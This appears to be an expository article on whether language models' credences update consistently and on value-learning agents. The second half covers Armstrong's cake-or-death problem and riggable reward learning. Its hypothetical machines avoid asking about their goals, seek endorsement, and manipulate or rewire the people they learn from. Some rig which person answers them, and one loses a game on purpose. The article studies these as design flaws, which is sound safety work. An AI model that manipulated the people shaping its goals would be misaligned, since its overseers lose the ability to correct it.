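Researchers can test whether a language model's probabilities are consistent with each other even if the model doesn't hold beliefs the way a person does. They can read the probabilities from the model's internal calculations, prompt the model for them, or have someone estimate them from its text. These methods can give different probabilities, so a study's results can depend on which one it uses.

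In an early study, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 a series of simulated coin flips and had them generate more. The flips a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions. Given 50 flips, most models passed this test when they generated 25 more, but violations were more common when they generated 100. The researchers called the effect "introspective hallucination", because a model could change its predictions just by querying itself.

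He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes in more realistic tasks. They used questions from forecasting sites, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. A model reasoned in writing, step by step, and the researchers assigned a credence to each stage of the text. They then fitted a line through the results:

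change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a rational agent, M should be zero, because the present credence doesn't help predict the next change. A positive slope means higher credences tend to be followed by larger rises or smaller falls, which He and colleagues call *entrenchment*. A negative slope suggests overreaction. If M is 0.10, for example, a claim with a credence of 0.8 will rise by 0.05 more at the next step, on average, than a claim with a credence of 0.3.

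The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, each with three sets of instructions. When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions.

| Task | Average slope per reasoning step |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 |
| Disputed opinions | 0.103 |

These slopes are small, but they apply to a single step of reasoning and can add up over a long argument. Telling a model to be critical of its own opinion hardly helped. The average slope was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. All three negative slopes came from the paper decisions and, oddly, from models told to argue only for what they already believed. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the slopes was clearly different from zero.

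You can't tell from a nonzero slope which credence is wrong. If a model's opinions reliably become stronger as it reasons, perhaps they should have been stronger to begin with, but the accuracy results count against this. Among the set-ups in which a model reasoned alone about forecasts, a slope near zero went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, and a slope of 0.04 went with a score worse than 0.25. This is only a correlation across set-ups, and He and colleagues found no such link for the paper decisions.

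A bigger problem is that a separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and supplied the credences. Its instructions were to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the study measures how much each step of an argument would change a reader's credence. That is a good way to measure whether the text could mislead someone, but the model that wrote the text may have had a fixed answer all along. Two people who rated about 20 problems each mostly agreed with GPT-4o, which suggests that human readers would change their credences in similar ways.

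### Asking a model the same question repeatedly

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used multiple-choice questions so that they could calculate a model's exact probability for each option without a judge. They told two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same question repeatedly, with all the earlier answers in view. As with the coin flips, a model's own answers shouldn't change its probabilities on average.

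The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. The researchers reduced the drift either by collecting a few separate answers to the question first and putting them in the prompt, or by training the model so that its early probabilities matched the ones it would reach later.

The drift made Llama less accurate. On a test of common sense, it was right 78% of the time when asked once and 50% of the time when its answer came from the repeated sequence. Putting five separate answers in the prompt brought its accuracy back to 78%.

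Greater consistency did not always make the probabilities more trustworthy, however. On a set of school science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.125 for the original model asked once, 0.194 for the trained model with one earlier answer in the prompt, and 0.085 for the trained model with five. Kim and colleagues conclude that the absence of drift is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but not sufficient. For example, a program that gives every claim a credence of 0.9 and never changes it will pass any test for predictable changes.

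### When new evidence arrives

In the studies so far, the models received no new facts while reasoning. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that did receive new facts, in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best chemical recipe or molecule among hundreds or thousands of candidates. In each round, a model chose a small batch of experiments and saw the results before choosing the next batch.

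A judge, GPT-5-mini, used the model's reasoning in each round to estimate the model's credence that each ingredient was part of the best recipe. The researchers then applied the movement test and the Martingale Score to these estimates. Here the models overreacted, as their credences moved too much and the slope was negative at every step. The first results moved the credences about three times as far as later results did.

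Noise in the judge's estimates can create exactly this pattern. Suppose a model's credence is always 0.50, but the judge reads it as 0.40 or 0.60 at random. The next reading will average 0.50 either way, so the credence seems to fall predictably after a reading of 0.60 and rise predictably after a reading of 0.40. The slope comes out as −1, although the model's credence never changed. The average movement is 0.02 per step, even though uncertainty does not fall.

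More generally, if the errors are independent and have variance σ², they add 2σ² to the movement at each step. They also change a rational agent's slope from zero to −σ²/(V + σ²), where V is the variance of the agent's real credences. Akke and colleagues corrected for this in two ways.

1. For the slope, they stopped using the reading at the start of each change, because an error in that reading also affects the change. They used the reading one step earlier as a stand-in, since its error has nothing to do with the later change.
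2. For movement, they estimated the noise from how often consecutive changes cancel each other out, and subtracted it. A reading that is too high by chance produces a rise and then a fall, whereas a rational agent's real changes show no such pattern.

They checked the method on a simulated agent that reasoned perfectly but whose credences they could read only with noise.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction | Correct value |
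|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.035 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Excess movement per step | 0.024 | −0.001 | 0 |

The language models still overreacted after the correction. If anything, the correction for movement understates their overreaction, because a real overreaction in one round that the model reversed in the next would look like a noisy reading.

By the same reasoning, if the judge's errors in the earlier study of entrenchment were independent, they pushed the measured slopes down, and the true slopes would be more positive than the reported ones. But the judge read a whole chain of reasoning at once, so its errors at different steps may well be related, and the correction doesn't cover that case.

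Entrenchment and overreaction are compatible. A model may become more confident in its first opinion when it has only its own reasoning to go on, then give too much weight to a few experimental results when it is shown them. Akke and colleagues interpret the two sets of results this way. But nobody has yet shown both effects with the same models and the same questions, and the two studies used different generations of models.

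Akke and colleagues also checked whether the judge's estimates matched what the models did. They inferred a second set of credences from the ingredients each model chose, which had a correlation of 0.76 with the judge's estimates. Both sets showed overreaction, so the result is unlikely to come only from dramatic wording in the models' reasoning. Still, in 35% of batches the model left out an ingredient that the judge had rated most likely to be best. The model may have been exploring in those cases, or its written reasoning may not have reflected what determined its choice.

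### Which experiments the models choose

An experiment is a kind of question, so the biochemical study is also evidence about whether models ask questions whose answers they can't predict. In 92% of cases, the models' written reasoning mentioned exploring untested options. But they chose experiments close to ones already listed in the prompt and avoided the candidates for which a statistical model's predictions were most uncertain. How strongly a model expressed an intention to explore did not correlate with how new or unusual its choices were.

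An extra sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty made no difference. Giving them a statistical program that estimated the uncertainty helped somewhat. Also removing the list of past results from the prompt, so that the models could learn from those results only through the program, had the largest effect. The models then sought out uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option in proportion to its chance of being the best.

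Choosing a predictable experiment can be sensible. The aim was to find a good recipe within a limited number of trials, and testing one similar to the best so far may help with that. The study couldn't establish whether removing the list improved the final results, and the effect seemed to vary with the problem. It does show that a model's statement that it is asking in order to learn is poor evidence that it will learn much from the answer.

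## Why might a machine that learns its goals avoid a useful question?

The assistant in the folder example didn't know what the owner wanted, but its own utilities never changed. Some researchers have proposed machines that also revise their goals by learning from people what is worth pursuing. If the designers get the revision rule slightly wrong, such a machine can calculate a better expected result from never hearing what people want.

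### Value learning

In *value learning*, a machine starts out unsure which of several utility functions is the correct one, and changes its credences in them as people answer its questions or react to what it does. According to the LessWrong page *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey suggested the idea in 2011 as an alternative to training a machine to maximize a reward signal, which can come apart from what people value. The machine picks the action a with the highest value of

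Σ P(w|e, a) × [Σ u(w) × P(C(u)|w)]

The first sum runs over possible worlds. A world w is a whole history, including what the machine will do and what people will tell it, and e is the evidence so far. The second sum runs over the candidate utility functions. Each candidate u assigns utility u(w) to world w, and C(u) is the claim that u is correct. So the machine scores each world by adding up the utilities the candidates assign to it, each weighted by how likely that candidate is to be correct in that world.

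The last term, P(C(u)|w), contains the rule for learning. In *Value loading*, Dewey gives the example of a machine that trusts its programmers completely. The utility function that ranks cake above death is correct with probability 1 in a world where they have said that cake is better than death, and with probability 0 in a world where they have said the opposite.

### Judging later choices by present values

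Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tested this formula on a deliberately silly case in his 2012 post *Cake, or death!* A machine assigns a 50% probability to each of two utility functions. One gives 1 for every cake the machine bakes for someone, and the other gives 1 for every death it causes. The machine can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before choosing, it can ask its programmer, without penalty, whether cake or death is better, and the answer will settle which utility function is right.

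| What happens first | Value of one cake | Value of three deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer says "cake" | 1 | 0 |
| The programmer says "death" | 0 | 3 |
| The machine doesn't ask | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If the machine doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up making one cake, worth 1, or causing three deaths, worth 3. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than 1.5, so the machine should ask.

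But an early version of the formula replaced P(C(u)|w) with P(C(u)|e, a), the machine's credence given its present evidence and the action it is considering. This credence stays at 0.5 whichever answer comes back, so the machine values every outcome using the bottom row of the table. It predicts that after "cake" it will make a cake, which it now values at 0.5, and that after "death" it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Silence is worth 1.5, so the machine doesn't ask.

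Armstrong called this the *naive* cake-or-death problem. By its present values, a machine with this flaw can never gain from a question about its goals, because whatever it would do after the answer is worth no more than the best thing it could do now. The post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to bring you a sandwich but doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. By its present mixed values, either destination is worth half a delivery, including the one it would choose after finding out where you are. So it won't accept even a tiny loss to find out, and half the time it will take the sandwich to the wrong place.

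The mistake is easy to fix once someone has noticed it. The machine has to judge each later choice by the values that will be correct in the world where it makes that choice.

### Foreseeing the answer

In the *sophisticated* version of the problem, the machine has the right formula and has also worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but it still updates only on hearing the answer. If it asks, it will be in the top row of the table and will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay in the bottom row and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. So it kills three people without asking, although it knows what the programmer would have said.

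A machine with the opposite problem would be too eager to ask. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers a machine that can make three cakes or cause one death. Without an answer, the machine makes three cakes and values each at 0.5, for a total of 1.5. If it hears "cake", it makes the same three cakes, but they are worth 3. It would therefore give up as much as 1.5 to hear a word it already expects. Its question would be an *endorsement request*, made to get an expected yes rather than to find out what the person thinks.

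Both machines break the rule about foreseeable changes of belief. Each has a credence of 0.5 that cake is correct and is certain that asking would raise this to 1, so no possible fall balances the rise. By the theorem, an answer that an agent is certain it will get can't change its credences if it conditionalizes, so something other than conditionalization must be changing the machines' credences.

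The bottom row causes the problem. The learning rule sets the probability that cake is correct to 0.5 in any world where the machine doesn't ask, whatever the programmer would have said. A commenter on the 2012 post pointed out that the problem disappears if a "world" also specifies what would happen under each of the machine's possible strategies. There would then be two worlds where the machine doesn't ask, one where the programmer would have said "cake" and one where the answer would have been "death". A machine that foresees "cake" can rule out the second. In the first, cake is correct, so three deaths are worth 0 and one cake is worth 1, as if the machine had asked.

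Good's theorem doesn't protect the faulty machine either, because asking changes both its credences and the value it assigns to outcomes. Three deaths count for 1.5 if it doesn't ask, and for nothing if it asks and is told "cake".

### Two conditions on learning

Armstrong's remedy in 2012 was to require that no action, including doing nothing, should change the machine's expected credence in any candidate utility function:

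E[P(C(u)) | a] = P(C(u)), for every action a and every candidate u

He called this "conservation of expected correctness" and, in the 2015 paper, "conservation of expected ethics". The machine may still learn a lot. If it is unsure what the programmer will say, asking will move its credence from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, but the average is still 0.5.

In 2014 Armstrong decided that this version gave too much weight to the default of doing nothing, and proposed comparing actions with each other instead:

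E[P(C(u)) | a] = E[P(C(u)) | b], for all actions a and b

If asking the question would lead the machine to value cake, not asking must also lead it to value cake. So the machine gains nothing by avoiding the question or by rushing to hear the answer.

Neither condition fixes what the credence should be. A machine that ignored its programmer and stayed at 0.5 forever would satisfy both. The designers have to add that the programmer's answer settles the question, and then a machine that foresees "cake" must already have a credence of 1 in cake. It will make one cake, worth 1, whether or not it asks, so it no longer avoids the question but gains nothing by asking it.

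Armstrong compares his condition to van Fraassen's reflection principle, and both have a similar limit. If you know that a drug will give you a belief, you shouldn't adopt that belief now. Likewise, a machine that foresees a saboteur rewriting its goals shouldn't adopt the saboteur's goals in advance. Armstrong's condition makes sense only for changes that the designers regard as legitimate learning.

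Reflection on values can also be worthwhile under a related condition. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* assumes that your present valuation of an option equals the valuation you expect to have after considering it more carefully. It then proves that considering your best option in more detail has positive expected value if you are unsure what you will conclude, because you may discover better and worse ways of carrying it out and can then choose the better one.

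### The child and the cookie

Armstrong's standard example is a child who gets its morality from its parents and wants a cookie. The child strongly suspects its mother would say that taking one is wrong. But the child hasn't asked, and since its mother hasn't said so yet, it takes the cookie with a clear conscience.

Some readers couldn't see how such a child could violate conservation of expected evidence, since Armstrong's agents seemed to be ordinary Bayesians. In *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, a 2014 post, Armstrong agreed that the child can be consistent. Suppose it values leaving the cookie at 0, taking it without having been forbidden at 1, and taking it after a refusal at −1. If it asks, it will be told no and leave the cookie, for a value of 0, whereas taking the cookie without asking is worth 1. Any expected utility maximizer with those values would therefore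 not ask.

According to Armstrong, the problem is that these aren't the kind of values we want a machine to learn. Whether stealing is wrong shouldn't depend on whether the Milky Way contains an even number of pulsars, even though logic allows it, and values shouldn't depend on whether anyone has asked about them either. Conservation of expected evidence applies only to facts that your decisions don't affect. You can't change your expected estimate of how many pulsars there were last year, but you can easily change your expectation of what you will do in the next ten seconds. Under Armstrong's condition, designers must make the correct values a fact that the machine's decisions don't affect, like the number of pulsars last year.

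Readers also questioned whether the child was uncertain about morality. One suggested that the child already knows stealing is wrong, and has noticed that parents punish open defiance more than a plausible mistake. Another compared this to a manager who pays staff by their sales, forbids any shady method they ask about, and avoids finding out how they made the sales. Armstrong conceded that the example wasn't perfect. In these cases, disobeying an explicit order may be an extra wrong, so it can be reasonable to treat hearing the order as important. That reason doesn't apply to the cake-or-death machine, because nobody designed it to value obedience. Its programmers wanted to tell it what is good, but their formula accidentally made it matter whether they had done so.

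### Statements that mix values and facts

In the same 2014 post that proposed comparing actions, Armstrong described the *ultra-sophisticated* problem, which neither condition prevents. The machine is again split 50-50 between cake and death, but this time it has one attempt at producing one cake or one death. One task is easy and always succeeds, while the other is hard and succeeds a tenth of the time. The machine doesn't know which is which, so it considers four worlds equally likely. Someone whose moral judgment it trusts then says, "the right task is the hard one."

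| World | Chance of success at cake | Chance of success at death | After the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake is right and easy | 1 | 0.1 | Impossible |
| Cake is right and hard | 0.1 | 1 | Possible |
| Death is right and hard | 1 | 0.1 | Possible |
| Death is right and easy | 0.1 | 1 | Impossible |

Before the statement, the machine can do no better than try to make a cake. That succeeds 55% of the time, and cake is the right goal half the time, so its expected utility is 0.275. After the statement, the same attempt has an expected utility of only 0.05, because cake is right in just one of the two remaining worlds and the attempt succeeds there 10% of the time. Even if the machine then learned everything else, its expected utility couldn't exceed 0.1.

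But its credence that cake is right is 0.5 both before and after the statement, so listening and not listening both satisfy the two conditions. If the machine foresees the statement but updates only on hearing it, it has a reason to avoid the speaker, or to do something worse to keep the speaker quiet. In a similar case in the 2015 paper, the machine can make three of the easy thing or one of the hard thing, and will learn which is right before it acts. The statement then lowers its expected utility from 1.5 to 1.

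The conditions don't cover this because they apply only to the overall credence in each goal. The statement changes how that credence depends on the facts. The probability that cake is right given that cake is easy falls from 0.5 to 0, and the probability given that cake is hard rises from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel out, so the overall credence stays at 0.5.

Armstrong's first repair was to extend the rule to every statement that combines claims about the correct values with events that the machine's actions don't affect. In 2015 he put it more simply, for any fact h:

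E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

If a machine obeys this condition and foresees the statement, it already believes the statement, so it can't gain by avoiding it. Armstrong felt that this repair was enough, but he had felt the same about the earlier conditions and said that his intuition was probably unreliable here. He also didn't know how to build a machine that satisfies the new condition, or whether the condition was too strong to be useful.

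### Would a Bayesian learner do this?

Several readers of the 2014 post thought the problem couldn't arise, because bad news often lowers your expected utility without giving you a reason to avoid it. One imagined a machine that knows an action is equally likely to be worth 0.1 or 1, and then hears from a trusted person that it is worth 0.1. The machine would have no reason to wish it had killed this person before hearing the news.

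The arithmetic supports these readers as long as the machine doesn't know what it will hear. The speaker was equally likely to say that the right task is the easy one, which would have raised the machine's expected utility to 0.5. The average of 0.05 and 0.5 is 0.275, so listening does no harm. If the machine will also find out which task is easy before it acts, listening raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.55. If the machine is a proper Bayesian and can foresee that the speaker will say "hard", its expected utility is already 0.05, and refusing to listen won't raise it.

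Armstrong replied that being told something differs from knowing that you would be told it, and that a machine's rule for updating its values may respond only to being told. He agreed that this is a stupid way to reason, though he thought many children and adults do it. He argued that conservation holds automatically for beliefs about fixed facts, but that designers have to build it in for values.

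Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) gave a formal version of the readers' objection in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. They treat the correct utility function as a hidden fact about the environment, using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent acts on incomplete information about the true state of the world. The machine's beliefs about its objective can change, but the objective stays fixed, so the machine can't make its task easier by avoiding information. It also can't predict the programmer's answer without predicting the correct utility function, because that function determines the answer. In their version of cake or death, the best policy is to ask first, which has the familiar value of 2.

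Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that killing three people is the best act in one of the two states in which this model's machine can act. The machine asks first because that maximizes its expected reward, so its behavior is only as moral as the reward function someone wrote for it. This is a fair complaint about the model as an account of ethics, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that a machine with a fixed hidden target has no reason to avoid a free question.

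The harder problem is finding something to serve as the hidden fact. A commenter on Armstrong's *Proper value learning through indifference*, a 2014 post about a different remedy, explained that a "true utility function" protects the machine only if the machine believes it cannot affect that function. Nobody yet knew how to define such a function safely. Designers of an early system would find it much easier to point to an input field that the programmers fill in, but a machine can affect what people type there. The readers were therefore right about a machine that cannot affect its target, but Armstrong was worried about the machines that people might actually build.

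### A hundred Harrys and one Gertrude

In 2016 Armstrong described a toy case in which a machine controls nearly everything about the answer to its question. The machine considers it equally likely that its goal should be cake or death, and deaths are easier to produce. The world contains 100 people called Harry, who will say "cake" if asked, and one called Gertrude, who will say "death". The machine can choose whom to ask, but before it asks, it must create the next generation of 1,000 people, in any mixture of Harrys and Gertrudes. It may instead refuse to ask anyone, or remove its own learning process.

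If the machine can again either make one cake or cause three deaths, asking a Harry is worth 1, staying silent is worth 1.5 and asking Gertrude is worth 3. So it asks Gertrude, because it knows exactly what she will say. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls this kind of learning *riggable*, meaning that its expected result depends on what the machine itself does.

Conservation would require the same expected credence whoever the machine asks, but that credence is hard to determine. If the right answer is what a randomly chosen person would say, cake has a probability of 100/101, or about 99%. But if the machine fills the next generation with Gertrudes, 1,001 people out of 1,101 will say "death", and the probability of cake falls to about 9%. The designers could count only the views of the 101 people who already exist, but the rules of probability don't determine whose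 opinion should count.

A real system wouldn't need to create people to get a particular answer. Armstrong's 2015 paper lists subtler methods, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, or using ambiguous words. A machine could also exploit the fact that people respond differently to similar choices when they are described differently. For example, many people who would pull a lever to divert a runaway train, killing one person to save several others, would refuse to push someone in front of it.

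Some kinds of interference don't change the machine's average credence. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, another of Armstrong's 2016 posts, imagines a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, and a second robot that predicts what people will say and rewires them to say the opposite. If "cake" and "death" were equally likely before either robot acted, they still are afterwards, so the machine's expected credence stays at 0.5. The original formula gives rewiring people and then asking them a value of 2, the same as just asking them, so the machine has no reason to prefer leaving people alone.

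Both robots violate the stronger condition from 2015, provided it covers facts about what people would have said. Given that people would have said "cake" if nobody had interfered, the probability that cake is correct should be 1, but random rewiring lowers it to 0.5 and reversal lowers it to 0. A participant in a 2016 discussion, *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, likewise noted that forcing someone to answer at random satisfies the simple rule but not the conditional one. However, Armstrong had warned that designers might have to limit which facts the condition covers.

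## How can a machine be kept from choosing what it learns about its goals?

Designers can try to tie a machine's goals to a fact that its actions can't change. Armstrong's conditions on expected credences were meant to do this, but his example of the rewiring robots showed that a machine can keep those expectations fixed and still interfere with people. In 2020 he and three DeepMind researchers, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, replaced the conditions with exact definitions in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They also trained small simulated agents to show what goes wrong when a learning rule doesn't meet these definitions.

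"Online" here means that the machine learns its goals while pursuing them. Designers usually keep the two stages apart. Combining them lets people correct mistakes as they notice them, but it also lets the machine get more reward by changing what people tell it.

### One rule, three sets of beliefs

A child is choosing between banking and medicine, and will ask either its mother or its father which career to pursue. That parent's answer settles the matter. A *reward function* scores a complete history, meaning everything the agent does and observes, so it has the same role as the utility functions in the cake-or-death problem. It is easier to succeed as a banker, so the banker function gives the child 10 and the doctor function gives it 1.

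Each parent may say "banker" or "doctor", so there are four possible worlds. The child's *learning process* is the rule that assigns probabilities to the two reward functions, given what the child has done and heard. The rule is always to believe the parent the child asked, but its properties depend on how likely the child thinks each world is.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
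|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four worlds are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the bottom row, the child chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask its mother, because 10 is more than 1. A learning process is *riggable* if the reward function it leads to, on average, depends on the agent's policy (its plan for what to do in each situation). This average is a mixture of the candidate functions, each weighted by its expected probability. The mixture is all banker if the child asks its mother and all doctor if it asks its father, so this learning process is riggable.

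A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, every policy leads to the same mixture. The mixture is then a martingale, like the credences of someone who conditionalizes. In the top two rows, the mixture is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks. The choice of parent matters only in the two worlds where the parents disagree, so the process is unriggable whenever the child considers those two worlds equally likely.

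*Uninfluenceable* is a stronger condition. There must be some way of stating, for each possible world, how probable it is that each reward function is the correct one there. The agent's credences after any history must then follow from its beliefs about which world it is in:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | history)

This requirement is easy to satisfy if the parents always agree. "Banker" is correct in the world where both say "banker", "doctor" is correct in the world where both say "doctor", and the machine can learn which world it is in by asking either parent.

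If the parents might disagree, nothing can satisfy it. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother can't tell this world from the one where both parents say "banker", so it can be certain that banker is correct only if banker is correct in both. By the same argument, a child who hears "doctor" from its father can be certain of doctor only if doctor is correct in the world where the parents disagree. The child becomes certain in each case, but banker and doctor can't both be correct in that world.

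In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with how statisticians describe treatment effects. On Carey's reading, a process is uninfluenceable if the agent's choice makes no difference in any individual case, and unriggable if the differences average to zero.

A process that is unriggable only because differences average out can easily become riggable. Suppose the child in the middle row reads its mother's diary and discovers that she will say "banker". Asking her now leads to banker for certain, while asking the father still leads to banker half the time, so the process has become riggable even though the rule and the parents haven't changed. Armstrong's 2018 post *Reward function learning* makes this point with a household robot that can take its orders from an adult or from an infant who answers at random.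 The diary would do no harm in the top row, because there it would tell the child what both parents will say.

### What the trained agents did

In the experiments, this example takes place on a grid of twelve squares. The money is one square north of the agent's starting point, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west, and the mother two squares east. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 every turn. The agent can also head for either object without asking anyone, and its learning rule then leaves the two functions equally likely.

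That last option matters because an agent that may stay silent can affect the result even when it is sure what answer it would get. A child who was sure that both parents would say "doctor" couldn't affect the result if the child had to ask one of them.

The researchers trained two kinds of agent by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The *standard* agent believes the first parent it asks. For the *counterfactual* agent, the correct function is whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not the agent asks her. The researchers scored both agents by treating the mother's answer as correct.

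| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the correct function | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four worlds are equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
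| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can foresee what the mother will say, but its rule gives full weight to the banker function only after she has said it, so the agent spends four extra turns asking for her endorsement. The loss is small because she is close by. By the agent's calculation, the money is worth only 5 without her endorsement and 10 with it, so the agent should still go to her even if the whole trip took fifty turns.

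When both parents would say "doctor", asking either of them would leave the agent with a stethoscope worth 1. If it asks nobody, the banker function keeps half its weight, and the money seems worth 5. So the agent goes for the money without asking, just as the machine in the sophisticated cake-or-death problem chose the three deaths without asking. Under the correct function, it earns nothing and loses a turn.

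When the parents may disagree, either one's answer would satisfy the standard agent, so it asks the father, who is nearer. Half the time he agrees with the mother, and the agent earns 5.2 on average. Otherwise it fetches the wrong object and ends up with −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother and averages 5.0, slightly more than the 4.9 it would get by taking the money immediately.

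The agents had only 36 situations to learn about, and the researchers wrote the faulty rule themselves, so the results can't show how common such rules are in practice. But an agent doesn't need to be cunning to avoid a question, since a very simple program learned to do so by trial and error.

### Losing by every standard

The standard agent walked to the mother for an answer it could foresee, and did worse than it could have by *both* reward functions, since each penalizes the extra turns. Such losses can be much larger. Suppose the child is sure that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and asking the mother now brings a penalty of 1 under either function. The child asks its mother because it will get 9 by asking her and only 1 by asking its father. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker function (10 against 9) and the doctor function (1 against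 0).

Armstrong had described this effect in a 2018 post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, and a commenter responded with a case about asking permission. Designers want a machine to ask before it acts, so they make asking always score 2 more than acting without asking. The machine is considering whether to give someone heroin. The person will say no if asked, but if the machine gives them the drug without asking, it will see their ecstasy and conclude that they like it.

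| | Give heroin without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the machine will accept if it gives the heroin | 5 | 7 |
| Scores the machine will accept if it asks | −1 | 1 |

Asking is better in both rows, but the machine can reach only the 5 at the top left or the 1 at the bottom right. It therefore gives the person heroin without asking. The designers' bonus for asking is useless because the machine's choice determines which row applies.

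*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* proves that if the learning process is unriggable, an agent that maximizes expected reward will never choose a policy that is sure to do worse than another according to every candidate reward function. Given two such policies, you can pick a threshold score for each candidate that the better policy always beats and the worse policy never reaches. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average mixture of candidates, and therefore to the same average threshold. The better policy's expected reward is above that average, and the worse policy's is below it.

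The theorem requires the better policy to be *sure* to do better, not just to do better on average. Armstrong explained why in a 2018 post. Suppose two goals are equally likely to be correct, and doing nothing scores 0 on both. A machine could instead find out which goal is correct and pursue it, scoring 1 on that goal and −2 on the other. Its expected score on each goal is then −0.5, worse than doing nothing. But it always scores 1 on the correct goal, so it is right to find out.

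Riggable processes don't always cause a loss. If banking and medicine paid the same, the child would have no reason to favor one parent. But the paper proves that for every riggable process there is a *relabelling* of the rewards under which the agent accepts a guaranteed loss on every candidate. A relabelling changes the reward functions that the labels stand for but leaves the rule as it is, so the same actions and answers still lead to the same labels.

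The proof builds a table much like the one for heroin. If two actions lead to different mixtures, you can relabel the rewards so that the first action's mixture gives the first action 1 and the second action 2, while the second action's mixture gives them −1 and 0. The agent values each action by the mixture that action leads to, so it compares 1 with 0 and takes the first action, although the second is better by 1 under both mixtures. So you can't tell that a riggable process is harmless without knowing the rewards, and the reason for building such a machine was that nobody could write them down.

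The commenter wondered whether the machine could judge each action by its current estimate of the rewards and update the estimate only after seeing the result. This would remove its reason to steer the next update. Armstrong replied that the current estimate also depends on what the machine has already done. Like the sandwich drone, such a machine would also have no reason to ask about its goals.

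### Swapping goals before the coin toss

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides which side a machine plays in a chess game and which reward function it gets. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the machine can press a button that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. It would then play white and be rewarded if black wins, or play black and be rewarded if white wins.

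The process is unriggable, because each reward function has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the machine presses the button. But losing a game of chess is much easier than winning one, so the machine presses the button and then loses on purpose.

The process isn't uninfluenceable, because if the coin lands heads, the machine's goal depends on whether it presses the button. An uninfluenceable process would have to fix which goal is correct when the coin lands heads. The machine could still press the button, but this wouldn't change which goal is correct.

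You can't always tell by looking whether a rule has this property. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's 2020 introduction to the paper, uses the old riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. A machine has to learn from them which of two goals people prefer. It could ask a guard at random and believe the answer, or it could first make certain which guard is truthful and then ask that one.

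The machine can exploit the careful method, even though it looks better than the careless one. If the machine suspects that the truthful guard will name the harder goal, it can put off asking forever. If it is powerful enough, it can force the guard to name the easier one first. The careless method is a proper learning process because the machine learns a fact about what that guard says, even though the answer will be a lie half the time. Designers can therefore use the definitions to check whether a machine can steer what it learns, but not whether it is learning the right thing.

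There is a theorem that seems to make the chess example impossible. It states that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, as long as you allow enough possible worlds. Since expected rewards determine what the agent does, its behavior will be the same too. The catch is that the equivalent process may be learning very strange reward functions. For the child who considers all four worlds equally likely, the paper gives these:

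| World | "Correct" reward function |
|---|---|
| Both parents say "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| The parents disagree | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |
| Both parents say "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |

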